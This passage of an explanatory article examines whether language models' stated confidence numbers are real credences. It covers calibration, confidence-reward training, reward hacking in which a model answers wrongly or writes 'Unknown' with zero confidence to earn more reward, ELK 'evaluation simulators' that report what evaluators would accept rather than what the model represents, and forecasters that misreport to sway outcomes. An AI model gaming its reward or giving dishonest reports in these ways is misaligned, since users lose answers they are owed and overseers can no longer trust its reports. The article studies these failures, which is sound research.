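| Measures | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside the calibration error | Token AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 while average calibration error stayed the same |
| Calibration estimate | The formula and its bins | The calibration gap moved by at most 0.027 on average |
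| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for the gap | Five of 13 apparent flips in AUROC lacked support |
| Supplied answer | Its source and exact wording | Another correct name changed confidence by 0.114 |

Suppose the doctor asks for the percentage chance that our patient is ill, and the model writes "95". For the first digit, the model assigned probabilities of 0.5 to "9", 0.2 to "8", 0.2 to "7" and 0.1 to "6". After "9", it assigned 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "0".

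The first digit contributes $10 \times (0.5 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 6) = 81$, and the second contributes $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The reading is 85, ten points below the number in the text. If the doctor could run the model again after each possible first digit, she could work out the exact average. With second digits that average 3 after "8", 2 after "7" and 3 after "6", it would be 84.3, so the approximation is off by less than a point.

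She should watch for "100", which starts with a 1. If a tenth of the probability were on "100", the formula would count that answer as roughly 10 and make the reading about nine points too low. Asking for a number from 0 to 99 avoids this.

The dig

probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a number, not how confident it is that the number is right. The model had a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of writing "95", but this doesn't mean it is 40% confident that the chance of illness is 95%.

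Finally, the doctor looks up her labelled patients. Suppose 40 of them had readings between 80 and 90, and 28 of those were ill. Her forecast for our patient is 0.70, with a margin of about 0.14 either way because 40 patients is a small sample. She can record that the model wrote 95, that its digits averaged 85, and that 70% of patients with similar readings were ill, but she shouldn't record the 70% as the model's confidence.

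## Train the stated confidence with a scoring rule

So far the doctor has corrected the model's stated confidence after the model gives it. Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately, by scoring the stated number against whether the answer was correct. This can produce much better forecasts, but a badly chosen score can teach a model to give wrong answers when it could give correct ones.

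### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't train the number

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "Yes" for our patient and adds a confidence $q$. Its average reward is 0.7 whether it writes 20%, 70% or 100%, so this reward doesn't train the model to write one number rather than another.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then asked the model for its confidence. It was right 63.0% of the time but stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy gets by always claiming certainty. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance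 at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a data set of commonsense questions, where all their models got about 90% right, the same high confidence looked like good calibration.

### A reward for the answer and the number together

Damani and colleagues' remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

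$R = c - (q - c)^2$.

The new reward is the old reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives 0.99 and a wrong answer receives −0.81.

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the model's expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the probability that the answer is correct. If $q$ is set this way for every answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct.

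Both parts follow from a short calculation. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as with the patients earlier. The expected reward is therefore

$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$.

The average score is largest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model can always score higher by giving an answer that is more likely to be correct. For our patient, "Yes" with confidence 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, "Yes" with confidence 1 scores 0.40, and "No" with confidence 0.3 scores 0.09.

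For a maths answer, $p$ is the share of correct answers among the cases that the model can't tell apart. It can't reflect randomness in the outcome, because the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it.

### When a wrong answer pays better

Scoring rules only work on forecasters who can't change the outcome. A model that rates its own answer can change the outcome, because it also chooses the answer. It can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

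RLCR makes this unprofitable, but some similar rewards don't. Suppose the developers use the log score instead of the Brier score. The reward is then $1 + \ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and the best expected reward is

$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

Suppose the doctor asks for the name of a rare disease, and the model's best diagnosis is right 30% of the time. If the model gives that diagnosis with a confidence of 0.3, it earns $0.3 - 0.61 = -0.31$ on average. If it writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and the grader counts that as wrong, it earns 0. Because the score is strictly proper, accurate confidence still earns the most for any given answer, but the model earns more here by choosing an answer that is certain to be marked wrong.

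The table gives the highest expected reward for a sincere answer under four reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score | Minus the Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
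| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Under the log score, a sincere answer is worth giving only if it has more than about a 0.65 chance of being right. Our patient's "Yes" has a chance just above that.

Damani and colleagues built a game, Toy Arm, to see whether a model would find the loophole. Each task has five options, called arms, with unknown probabilities. The model sees between zero and five earlier draws and must predict the next one. It can also answer −1, which is never correct, and state a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these tasks. When trained with the Brier score, the model predicted the right arm 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. When trained with the log score, it answered −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect.

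The prompt had offered the model that option, and the game was hard enough to make it attractive. On HotpotQA the log score did little harm, with accuracy at 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score, and a calibration error of 0.07. But using the Brier score as the entire reward reduced accuracy there to zero, even though the model answered well before that training. This is the case in the last column of the table, where the sincere answer always earns a lower reward.

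### Selective failure on real questions

Partial collapse is harder to notice than total collapse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that a model can give up on some questions and keep trying on others. They call the general problem confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly, or declines to answer, because low confidence in a wrong answer earns more reward than a sincere attempt.

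They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on four sets of maths and reading questions. One was a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. Its accuracy on that set was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
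| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, because a sincere answer no longer earns reward on average when its chance of being right is below 0.5. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

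The damage depended heavily on the questions. On a set of difficult maths problems, the last two rewards in the table brought accuracy almost to zero at every level of difficulty. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, they lowered it by about one percentage point. Tan and colleagues also warn that overall accuracy can rise during training while the model abandons the hardest questions, so the developers may never notice.

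### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a correct answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, hacking never pays exactly when

$\dfrac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \dfrac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0$ for every $q$ between 0 and 1, and $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

The equation makes the true chance of being right a best value for $q$. The sign ensures that more confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at confidence 0. Checking this at 0 is enough because the gap between the two rewards never shrinks as confidence rises, and that gap is the rate at which the best expected reward increases with $p$.

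RLCR only just passes. Both ratios equal −2, and both rewards are 0 at $q = 0$. Any heavier weight on the Brier score would violate the last condition. The log score violates it at any weight, since $\ln q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0. With a log-score weight of about 0.19, though, the loophole affects only answers with a tiny chance of being right, and Tan and colleagues saw no reward hacking.

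The correctness reward also passes, but both of its ratios equal 0, so every number scores as well as the true chance. For the true chance to be the only best value, the ratios should be below 0 everywhere.

A reward can pass the test and still train badly, because the theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. A model trained with one of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, scored 33% on the easier problems in the difficult maths set, compared with 53% for a model trained with the correctness reward.

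Our doctor can avoid these problems by asking for the probability that the patient is ill, rather than the probability that the model's answer is correct. Writing "Unknown" doesn't change whether the patient is ill. If the hospital knows the diagnoses of past patients, it may not need reward training. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that applying a proper scoring rule directly to a model's probabilities reaches the same optimum as reward training, without the extra noise from sampling replies.

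### Penalties for wrong guesses

Benchmarks have the same weakness as the correctness reward. If a blank and a wrong answer both score 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of grading is one reason models state falsehoods confidently, and they propose changing how evaluations penalise errors.

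In the version that Tan and colleagues analyse, each test has a threshold $t$. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.8$ a wrong answer loses 4 points, the same ratio of harms that put the threshold for treating our patient at 0.8. Answering "Yes" for our patient would score $0.7 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$ on average, so the model should decline. With $t = 0.5$ the same answer would score 0.4 on average, so the model should give it.

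A single threshold trains a model only to decide whether to answer. Damani and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the same test with $t = 0.5$ on a different scale. When they then asked the model for a confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 from rewarding correctness alone.

Using every threshold at once gives a full scoring rule. Suppose a model that states $q$ takes all the tests, answers those with a threshold below $q$ and declines the rest. If each threshold $t$ has the weight $2(1-t)$, its total for a correct answer is

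$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-q)^2$,

and its total for a wrong answer is $-\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$. These are exactly RLCR's two rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that such totals resist hacking for any non-negative, continuous weights that keep the totals finite. So penalising wrong guesses in an exam and training confidence with a Brier score amount to the same policy, with one threshold in the first case and all of them in the second.

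### How well the trained number holds up

Damani and colleagues trained their main RLCR model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other data sets of trivia, maths, science and commonsense questions. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict when the correctness-only model was right.

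| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

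On questions like those in training, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other data sets, the error was 0.21, which is far better than 0.46 but still large. If a model with an error of that size gave a doctor answers marked "90%", those answers might be right only 70% of the time.

The AUROC hardly fell, however, so the model's confidence still ranked its answers usefully on unfamiliar subjects, even though the level of that confidence was off. A correction fitted to labelled cases can fix the level, but it couldn't have done much for the correctness-only model, whose numbers didn't rank its answers.

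The gain also varies between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B's calibration error was 0.38 with the correctness reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B's was 0.36 with the correctness reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of what might be wrong. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they added the analysis to the correctness-only model, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

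Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve the transfer by asking the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is correct, the reward falls as the two numbers move apart. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the confidence in the reasoning rises. After training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 under RLCR, and Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.22.

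With this extra term, the reward is no longer proper and favours a little underconfidence. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5 and an answer is right 70% of the time, the reward is highest at a stated confidence of $0.7/1.105$, or about 0.63. The underconfidence may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but part of the gain would then come from one bias offsetting another.

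### Forecasting systems

Forecasting tournaments are the clearest public test of whether people should adopt an AI system's probabilities. The systems forecast events they don't control, and organizers apply a scoring rule to the forecasts after the events, regardless of how the systems were built.

The best bots now forecast nearly as well as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

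Results on another benchmark are similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems now probably match superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), although the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024.

For most purposes that settles the forecast claim about these systems, and someone without time to study a question would do well to adopt the number. That is much weaker evidence about the credence claim, because the number often comes from a larger system rather than a single model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it to avoid extreme values. The top system on ForecastBench also merges the outputs of several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that such additions gained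 the top five bots 5 to 11 points per question in autumn 2025, compared with the same models without them. If three models give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and a program combines these into 0.75, none of the models needs to have a credence of 0.75.

Some of the skill may also come from other people's estimates, because ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do very well on those questions by repeating the price.

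RLCR's number doesn't have these problems, since a single model writes it about its own answer. Its AUROC of 0.68 on subjects outside its training is also some evidence that the model learned to detect signs of its own mistakes, not just which HotpotQA questions are hard. This model is therefore more likely than one that always writes 100% to have an internal state that plays something like the role of a credence.

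But the model writes the number after the answer, so the number can't have guided the answer. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers and weighted each one's vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. In this method, the program that counts the votes, rather than the model, uses the number.

Another of their experiments shows that training can change the stated confidence with little effect on the answers. They took the correctness-only model and trained just the analysis and the confidence with the Brier score, leaving the reasoning and the answer out of the loss. The calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08, while accuracy hardly moved, from 63.0% to 62.0%. But the AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was about what the model would have got by stating 62% every time, so training had corrected the average confidence and little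 else. RLCR's reward also doesn't depend on anything the model does after stating its confidence. If a model trained with RLCR wrote 0.7 for our patient and then prescribed a treatment that makes sense only above 0.8, it would lose no reward.

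## Judge reports on questions whose answers nobody can check

A scoring rule compares the model's number with an outcome, but sometimes a hospital has only an opinion about the outcome. Suppose no test can confirm our patient's disease, so a panel of specialists decides who has it. Of 100 patients with this kind of record, 70 are ill, but the panel diagnoses only 50 of those 70 and none of the other 30. Training on the panel's verdicts with a strictly proper loss moves the model's number to 0.5. This is the probability that the panel will diagnose such a patient, but it is 0.2 lower than the probability that the patient has the disease.

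A model that represented the chance of illness as 0.7 would score worse against the panel by reporting 0.7 than by reporting 0.5, with an average Brier score of 0.29 instead of 0.25.

### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the general problem, now usually called ELK. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions leading to good footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model may contain information about this tampering, and the problem is to train the model to report it.

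The standard illustration is a diamond in a guarded room. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, turns what the predictor represents into an answer. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". But people can only label scenes they understand, and both reporters answer correctly in all of those, so no score based on those answers alone can distinguish them.

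### Truthful and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem precise with a causal influence diagram, which shows how things affect one another, including a model's decisions and its reward. In the paper's main example, a weather reporter receives a question about the weather and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody has measured it.

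A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they decide, and latent otherwise. Here, sunshine is latent for both the model and its developers. The important part for ELK is that the developers don't observe it, so their reward can't depend on it directly. The model may still be much better than they are at inferring it. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model and a person both receive a drone's laser scans, but the person can't interpret them.

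An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world:

$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$ for every possible value $\hat{y}$,

where $o$ is what the model observes and $\Pr_A$ is its subjective probability.

This definition concerns best guesses, not credences. A model that says "ill" answers honestly whether its credence that our patient is ill is 0.7 or 0.51. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. But even a complete solution to ELK in this sense would give the doctor a diagnosis without a probability.

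A football referee can make an honest call that is false. Suppose he trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and today they are wrong. His call is honest, but it is false because he lacked information. A second referee believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, although they are always right. When he overrules them, he is also honest and wrong, but this time the cause is a bad model of the world, since his linesmen gave him the right information.

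Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the model's observations leave only one possible value of $Y$ and the model is capable enough. The proof relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, a system that acts nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of it. Once the error in the model's probabilities is below a half, the model gives the true value the highest probability.

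Our patient's case does not meet the first condition, because 30 in 100 people with this record are healthy. A reward for true answers would still favour the honest answer, "ill", because it is more likely to be true. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to train a model to give its honest best guess, as long as somebody can supply the correct answers.

### The impossibility theorem

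In practice, an evaluator supplies a judgement. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can predict, every model that earns the most reward gives dishonest answers. Our panel makes such mistakes if the patients it misses share a symptom that the model can see.

Their main theorem assumes a better evaluator, who is always right during training but makes mistakes somewhere else. Suppose the hospital trains only on patients whom the panel diagnoses correctly. A model could have the goal of naming the true diagnosis or the goal of naming the panel's verdict. For every patient in training, the same answer satisfies both goals. A model that pursues the second goal everywhere and is very good at it therefore earns full reward in training. Given a patient with a rare form of the disease that the panel mistakes for good health, it outputs "healthy",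 although it represents the patient as ill. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator. If a training strategy may produce any model that earns full reward in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

Identification fails here, as it did for the networks trained only on adults. The hospital could fix that earlier failure by adding children to the data, but it can't fix this one by adding patients whom the panel misdiagnoses, because it doesn't know who they are.

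According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". The theorem contains no probabilities, so a method that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 would fail this standard, as would a method that never produced one.

The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent, which means that, for all the developers know, it may output either model. The conclusion that it may output the evaluation simulator follows almost immediately. The proof mainly shows that full reward in training gives the developers no reason to rule out the simulator, but they might have other reasons to do so. Training algorithms find some functions much more easily than others, and if somebody showed that they reliably find the honest one, the premise would be false.

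### Would simplicity or access to the internals help?

A bias towards simple models could favour either a model that reports its own representation of whether the patient is ill or one that simulates the panel's verdict. The first only has to put into words what it already represents, whereas the simulator must also work out how the panel would react. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people say, so predicting the panel's verdict may add little complexity, and its own representation of the illness may be hard to translate into human terms.

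The Alignment Research Center, which published the original ELK report, looks for methods that would work even if the simulator were much simpler and faster. It offered prizes for such methods and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many proposals use the predictor's activations, so a theorem about behaviour doesn't cover them.

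One family of proposals penalises a reporter for depending on too many activations. The hope is that the translator and the simulator need different parts of the predictor, and that the translator needs fewer activations. But determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

Another proposal requires the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the predictor's activations change slightly. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would answer much the same about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty for abrupt changes should expose it. But the predictor might store facts as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning while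 barely changing the activations. The direct translator, rather than the human simulator, would then change its answers abruptly.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't establish that it usually would. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that some of them need further pessimistic assumptions. For a proposal that compresses the predictor's state, it expects the best compression to resemble direct translation in some places and human imitation in others in practice. Reporters seem quite likely to mix the two as well, which would be awkward for a doctor because she couldn't tell which kind of answer she was getting.

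Suppose autopsies later show that the hospital's panel misdiagnosed 40 patients. If a model trained on the panel's verdicts gave the correct diagnosis for most of them, it probably isn't simulating the panel. If it repeated the panel's mistakes, it may be simulating the panel, or its own best diagnoses may have been wrong in the same way. In both cases, the hospital can reason only by analogy about patients whose correct diagnosis nobody will ever learn.

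### The Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid using an evaluator. Its proposed system, the Scientist AI, would learn from statements that a program has marked either as facts or as records of what some source asserted. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts, and nearly everything else is recorded as a source's assertion. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not include the claim itself as a fact.

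The claim $X$ becomes a hidden variable whose truth the system has to infer. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, $P_n(X) = P_0(X \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal explanations of the world and $D_n$ is the data set.

Suppose a referring doctor writes "ill" for 90% of the ill patients with our kind of record and for 60% of the healthy ones. Before reading her note, the system should assign probability 0.7 to "the patient is ill" and $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$ to "the doctor will write that the patient is ill". After reading that she wrote "ill", it should be certain that she wrote it and assign $0.63/0.81$, or about 0.78, to the patient being ill. A model that only continues text has no separate output for that 0.78.

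The 90% and 60% are hard to establish if nobody can confirm a diagnosis. The notes alone are not enough, because doctors would also write "ill" in 81 of 100 notes if 81 patients were ill and the doctors were always right. Second opinions could help distinguish these explanations. Two infallible doctors would both write "ill" for 81% of patients, while two doctors with the 90% and 60% rates who err independently would both do so for 67.5%. But if all the doctors learned the same mistaken rule from one textbook, they would agree as often as infallible doctors do. The posterior would then depend on the prior and on other evidence, such as laboratory results.

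Bengio and colleagues expect other evidence to serve this purpose. A hidden variable for "the patient is ill" has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions, as well as many people's assertions. One fact about the world usually explains all of this more compactly than a separate account of each speaker. The argument is reasonable for well-studied diseases, but weaker where nearly all the evidence comes from assertions that share a source.

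Training must also never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its predictions. The predictor may forecast those effects, and a separate safety check may use the forecasts to withhold an answer, but the training objective must not use them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way is unlikely to become an agent that chooses its answers for their effects.

| Status | Part of the argument |
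|---|---|
| Proved | The exact posterior treats alike any futures that the prior and the past can't tell apart |
| Proved, given a bound on what training does | The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$ |
| Assumed | Training gets close to the posterior on the questions people will ask |
| Assumed | "X is true" comes to mean in the system what it means to people |
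| Argued informally | $C$ and $R$ are small |
| Not built | The program that marks the statements, for which the paper gives only requirements |
| Left to future work | An efficient way to approximate the posterior, and tests of the assumptions |

In the bound, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar losses, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice.

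To suggest how small $R$ could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a system that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to make 10,000 separate errors to cause a large harm. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But an evaluation simulator's errors would not be independent, because a predictor that had learned to report what people would accept could make all 10,000 for that one reason.

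### Does the impossibility theorem cover it?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others outlined in 2025. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues doesn't discuss the theorem, although Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, but it does respond to the ELK problem in general. The system would have to state in ordinary language the hidden variables it relies on and give each a probability, and the training loss would penalise inconsistencies among them. A user could then ask about $X$ itself instead of asking what people would say about $X$. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully resolve ELK, because the network could contain beliefs that it can't express as statements, but they argue that their safety bound doesn't need a full solution.

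In theory, the theorem doesn't apply to the Scientist AI, because only the posterior minimizes its training objective over every question in a fixed family, including those no evaluator can answer. A predictor that reported what people would accept would have a higher loss wherever that differed from the posterior, so training would distinguish between the two. But nobody can look up the posterior for an uncheckable question and compare the predictor's answer with it. A real loss would have to use the data and the consistency of the answers, and work on contrast-consistent search has shown that a probe can be perfectly consistent while tracking the wrong property. Until somebody specifies a loss that separates "X is true" from "people would accept X", the theorem remains a reason to doubt any actual version of the system.

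The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues require a model's answer to match its own subjective probabilities. Bengio and colleagues require the output to approximate the posterior without any strategic purpose, and they allow that the network's hidden layers might contain conclusions that its answers don't reveal. A Scientist AI that met their standard would support the forecast claim about our patient's 0.7, but the credence claim would still need evidence about what the network represents.

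### When the forecast changes the outcome

The rule against training on the effects of predictions matters even for questions that everyone can eventually check. Suppose a model forecasts whether a patient will be in hospital next month, and doctors who see a high number are more likely to admit the patient. Suppose also that if the model reports $p$, the probability of admission becomes $q = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The only report that matches the probability it produces is 0.5, because $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

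The expected Brier loss is again the outcome's unpredictability, $q(1-q)$, plus the squared error of the report, $(p-q)^2$.

| Report | Resulting probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.236 | 0.006 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The accurate report has the worst score. A forecaster who wants a good score should say 0 or 1, because an extreme report makes the outcome more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong. If she says 0, she believes the patient has a 20% chance of admission, so her number isn't her credence.

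In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study cases like this one. They prove that every strictly proper score has such cases, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring report is almost never exactly self-consistent. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the error of the best report is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5, so an influence of 0.1 allows an error of at most 0.05. Chan (2022) had already shown, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

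When there are only two outcomes, choosing a different score can bring the best report as close as we like to a self-consistent one, but the penalty for a mistake then has to vary enormously across the scale. No proper score can guarantee this closeness when there are three or more outcomes.

Self-consistency may not be enough either. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers reacted to them. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Minimizing expected loss therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10% over 90%, even though reporting 90% makes a run much more likely.

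The better remedy is to hold the outcomes fixed while fitting the number. If the hospital trains a new model each year on last year's admissions, training rewards the model for matching what happened, not for influencing what happens next. If the first report is 0.9, the next three yearly reports would be 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and later reports would eventually settle at 0.5. Training a model by reward on the outcomes of its own published forecasts removes this protection. Bengio and colleagues also fix the data during training. When a forecast could affect its own outcome, a separate program would look for a number that the predictor would still give once that number is public. If there were several such numbers, the program would choose among them by explicit criteria.

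Sometimes no single forecast can be correct, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing exactly when a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. If distancing always prevents this, any forecast above one half leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. The solution is to forecast the outcome under each policy separately, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are then correct, whatever the government does.

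A doctor can do the same by asking for one probability if she treats the patient and another if she doesn't. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail even for such conditional forecasts. Suppose 60% of patients recover with treatment and 10% without it. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the doctor treats the patient, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster says that nobody recovers with treatment, the doctor withholds it. Nobody tests the false forecast, and the expected loss on the honest 10% forecast is only 0.09. For decisions like this, they describe one remedy, which is to make part of the forecaster's score depend on how well the patient does. That removes the reason to lie, but it also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which the Scientist AI's designers want to avoid.

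## Test whether the number is coherent and guides the model's choices

An auditor can check a model's numbers against each other and against what the model does, even if nobody can find out whether our patient is ill. These checks correspond to coherence and use, two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. They test the claim that the numbers are credences more directly than calibration does, because a forecast can be excellent without guiding any choice.

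The table runs from the weakest evidence of a credence to the strongest.

| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complements add up to 1, and no conjunction is more probable than its parts | The numbers could all come from one set of credences, though a printed table would pass too | The numbers can't all be right |
| A probability equals the weighted average of its conditional values | Answers to more distantly related questions also fit together | The patient's probability depends on how the auditor splits up the question |
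| Imagined data leave the average prediction unchanged | The model could be updating by Bayes' theorem | It isn't, at least on data of that kind |
| The model's choices fit its stated number | A nearly rational agent with that credence could have made the same choices | No such agent could, so the number isn't the whole of what guides the choices |
| A change to the internal state behind the number changes the choices | That state helps to cause the choices | The state does nothing here, or the auditor changed the wrong one |

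### Checking the numbers against each other

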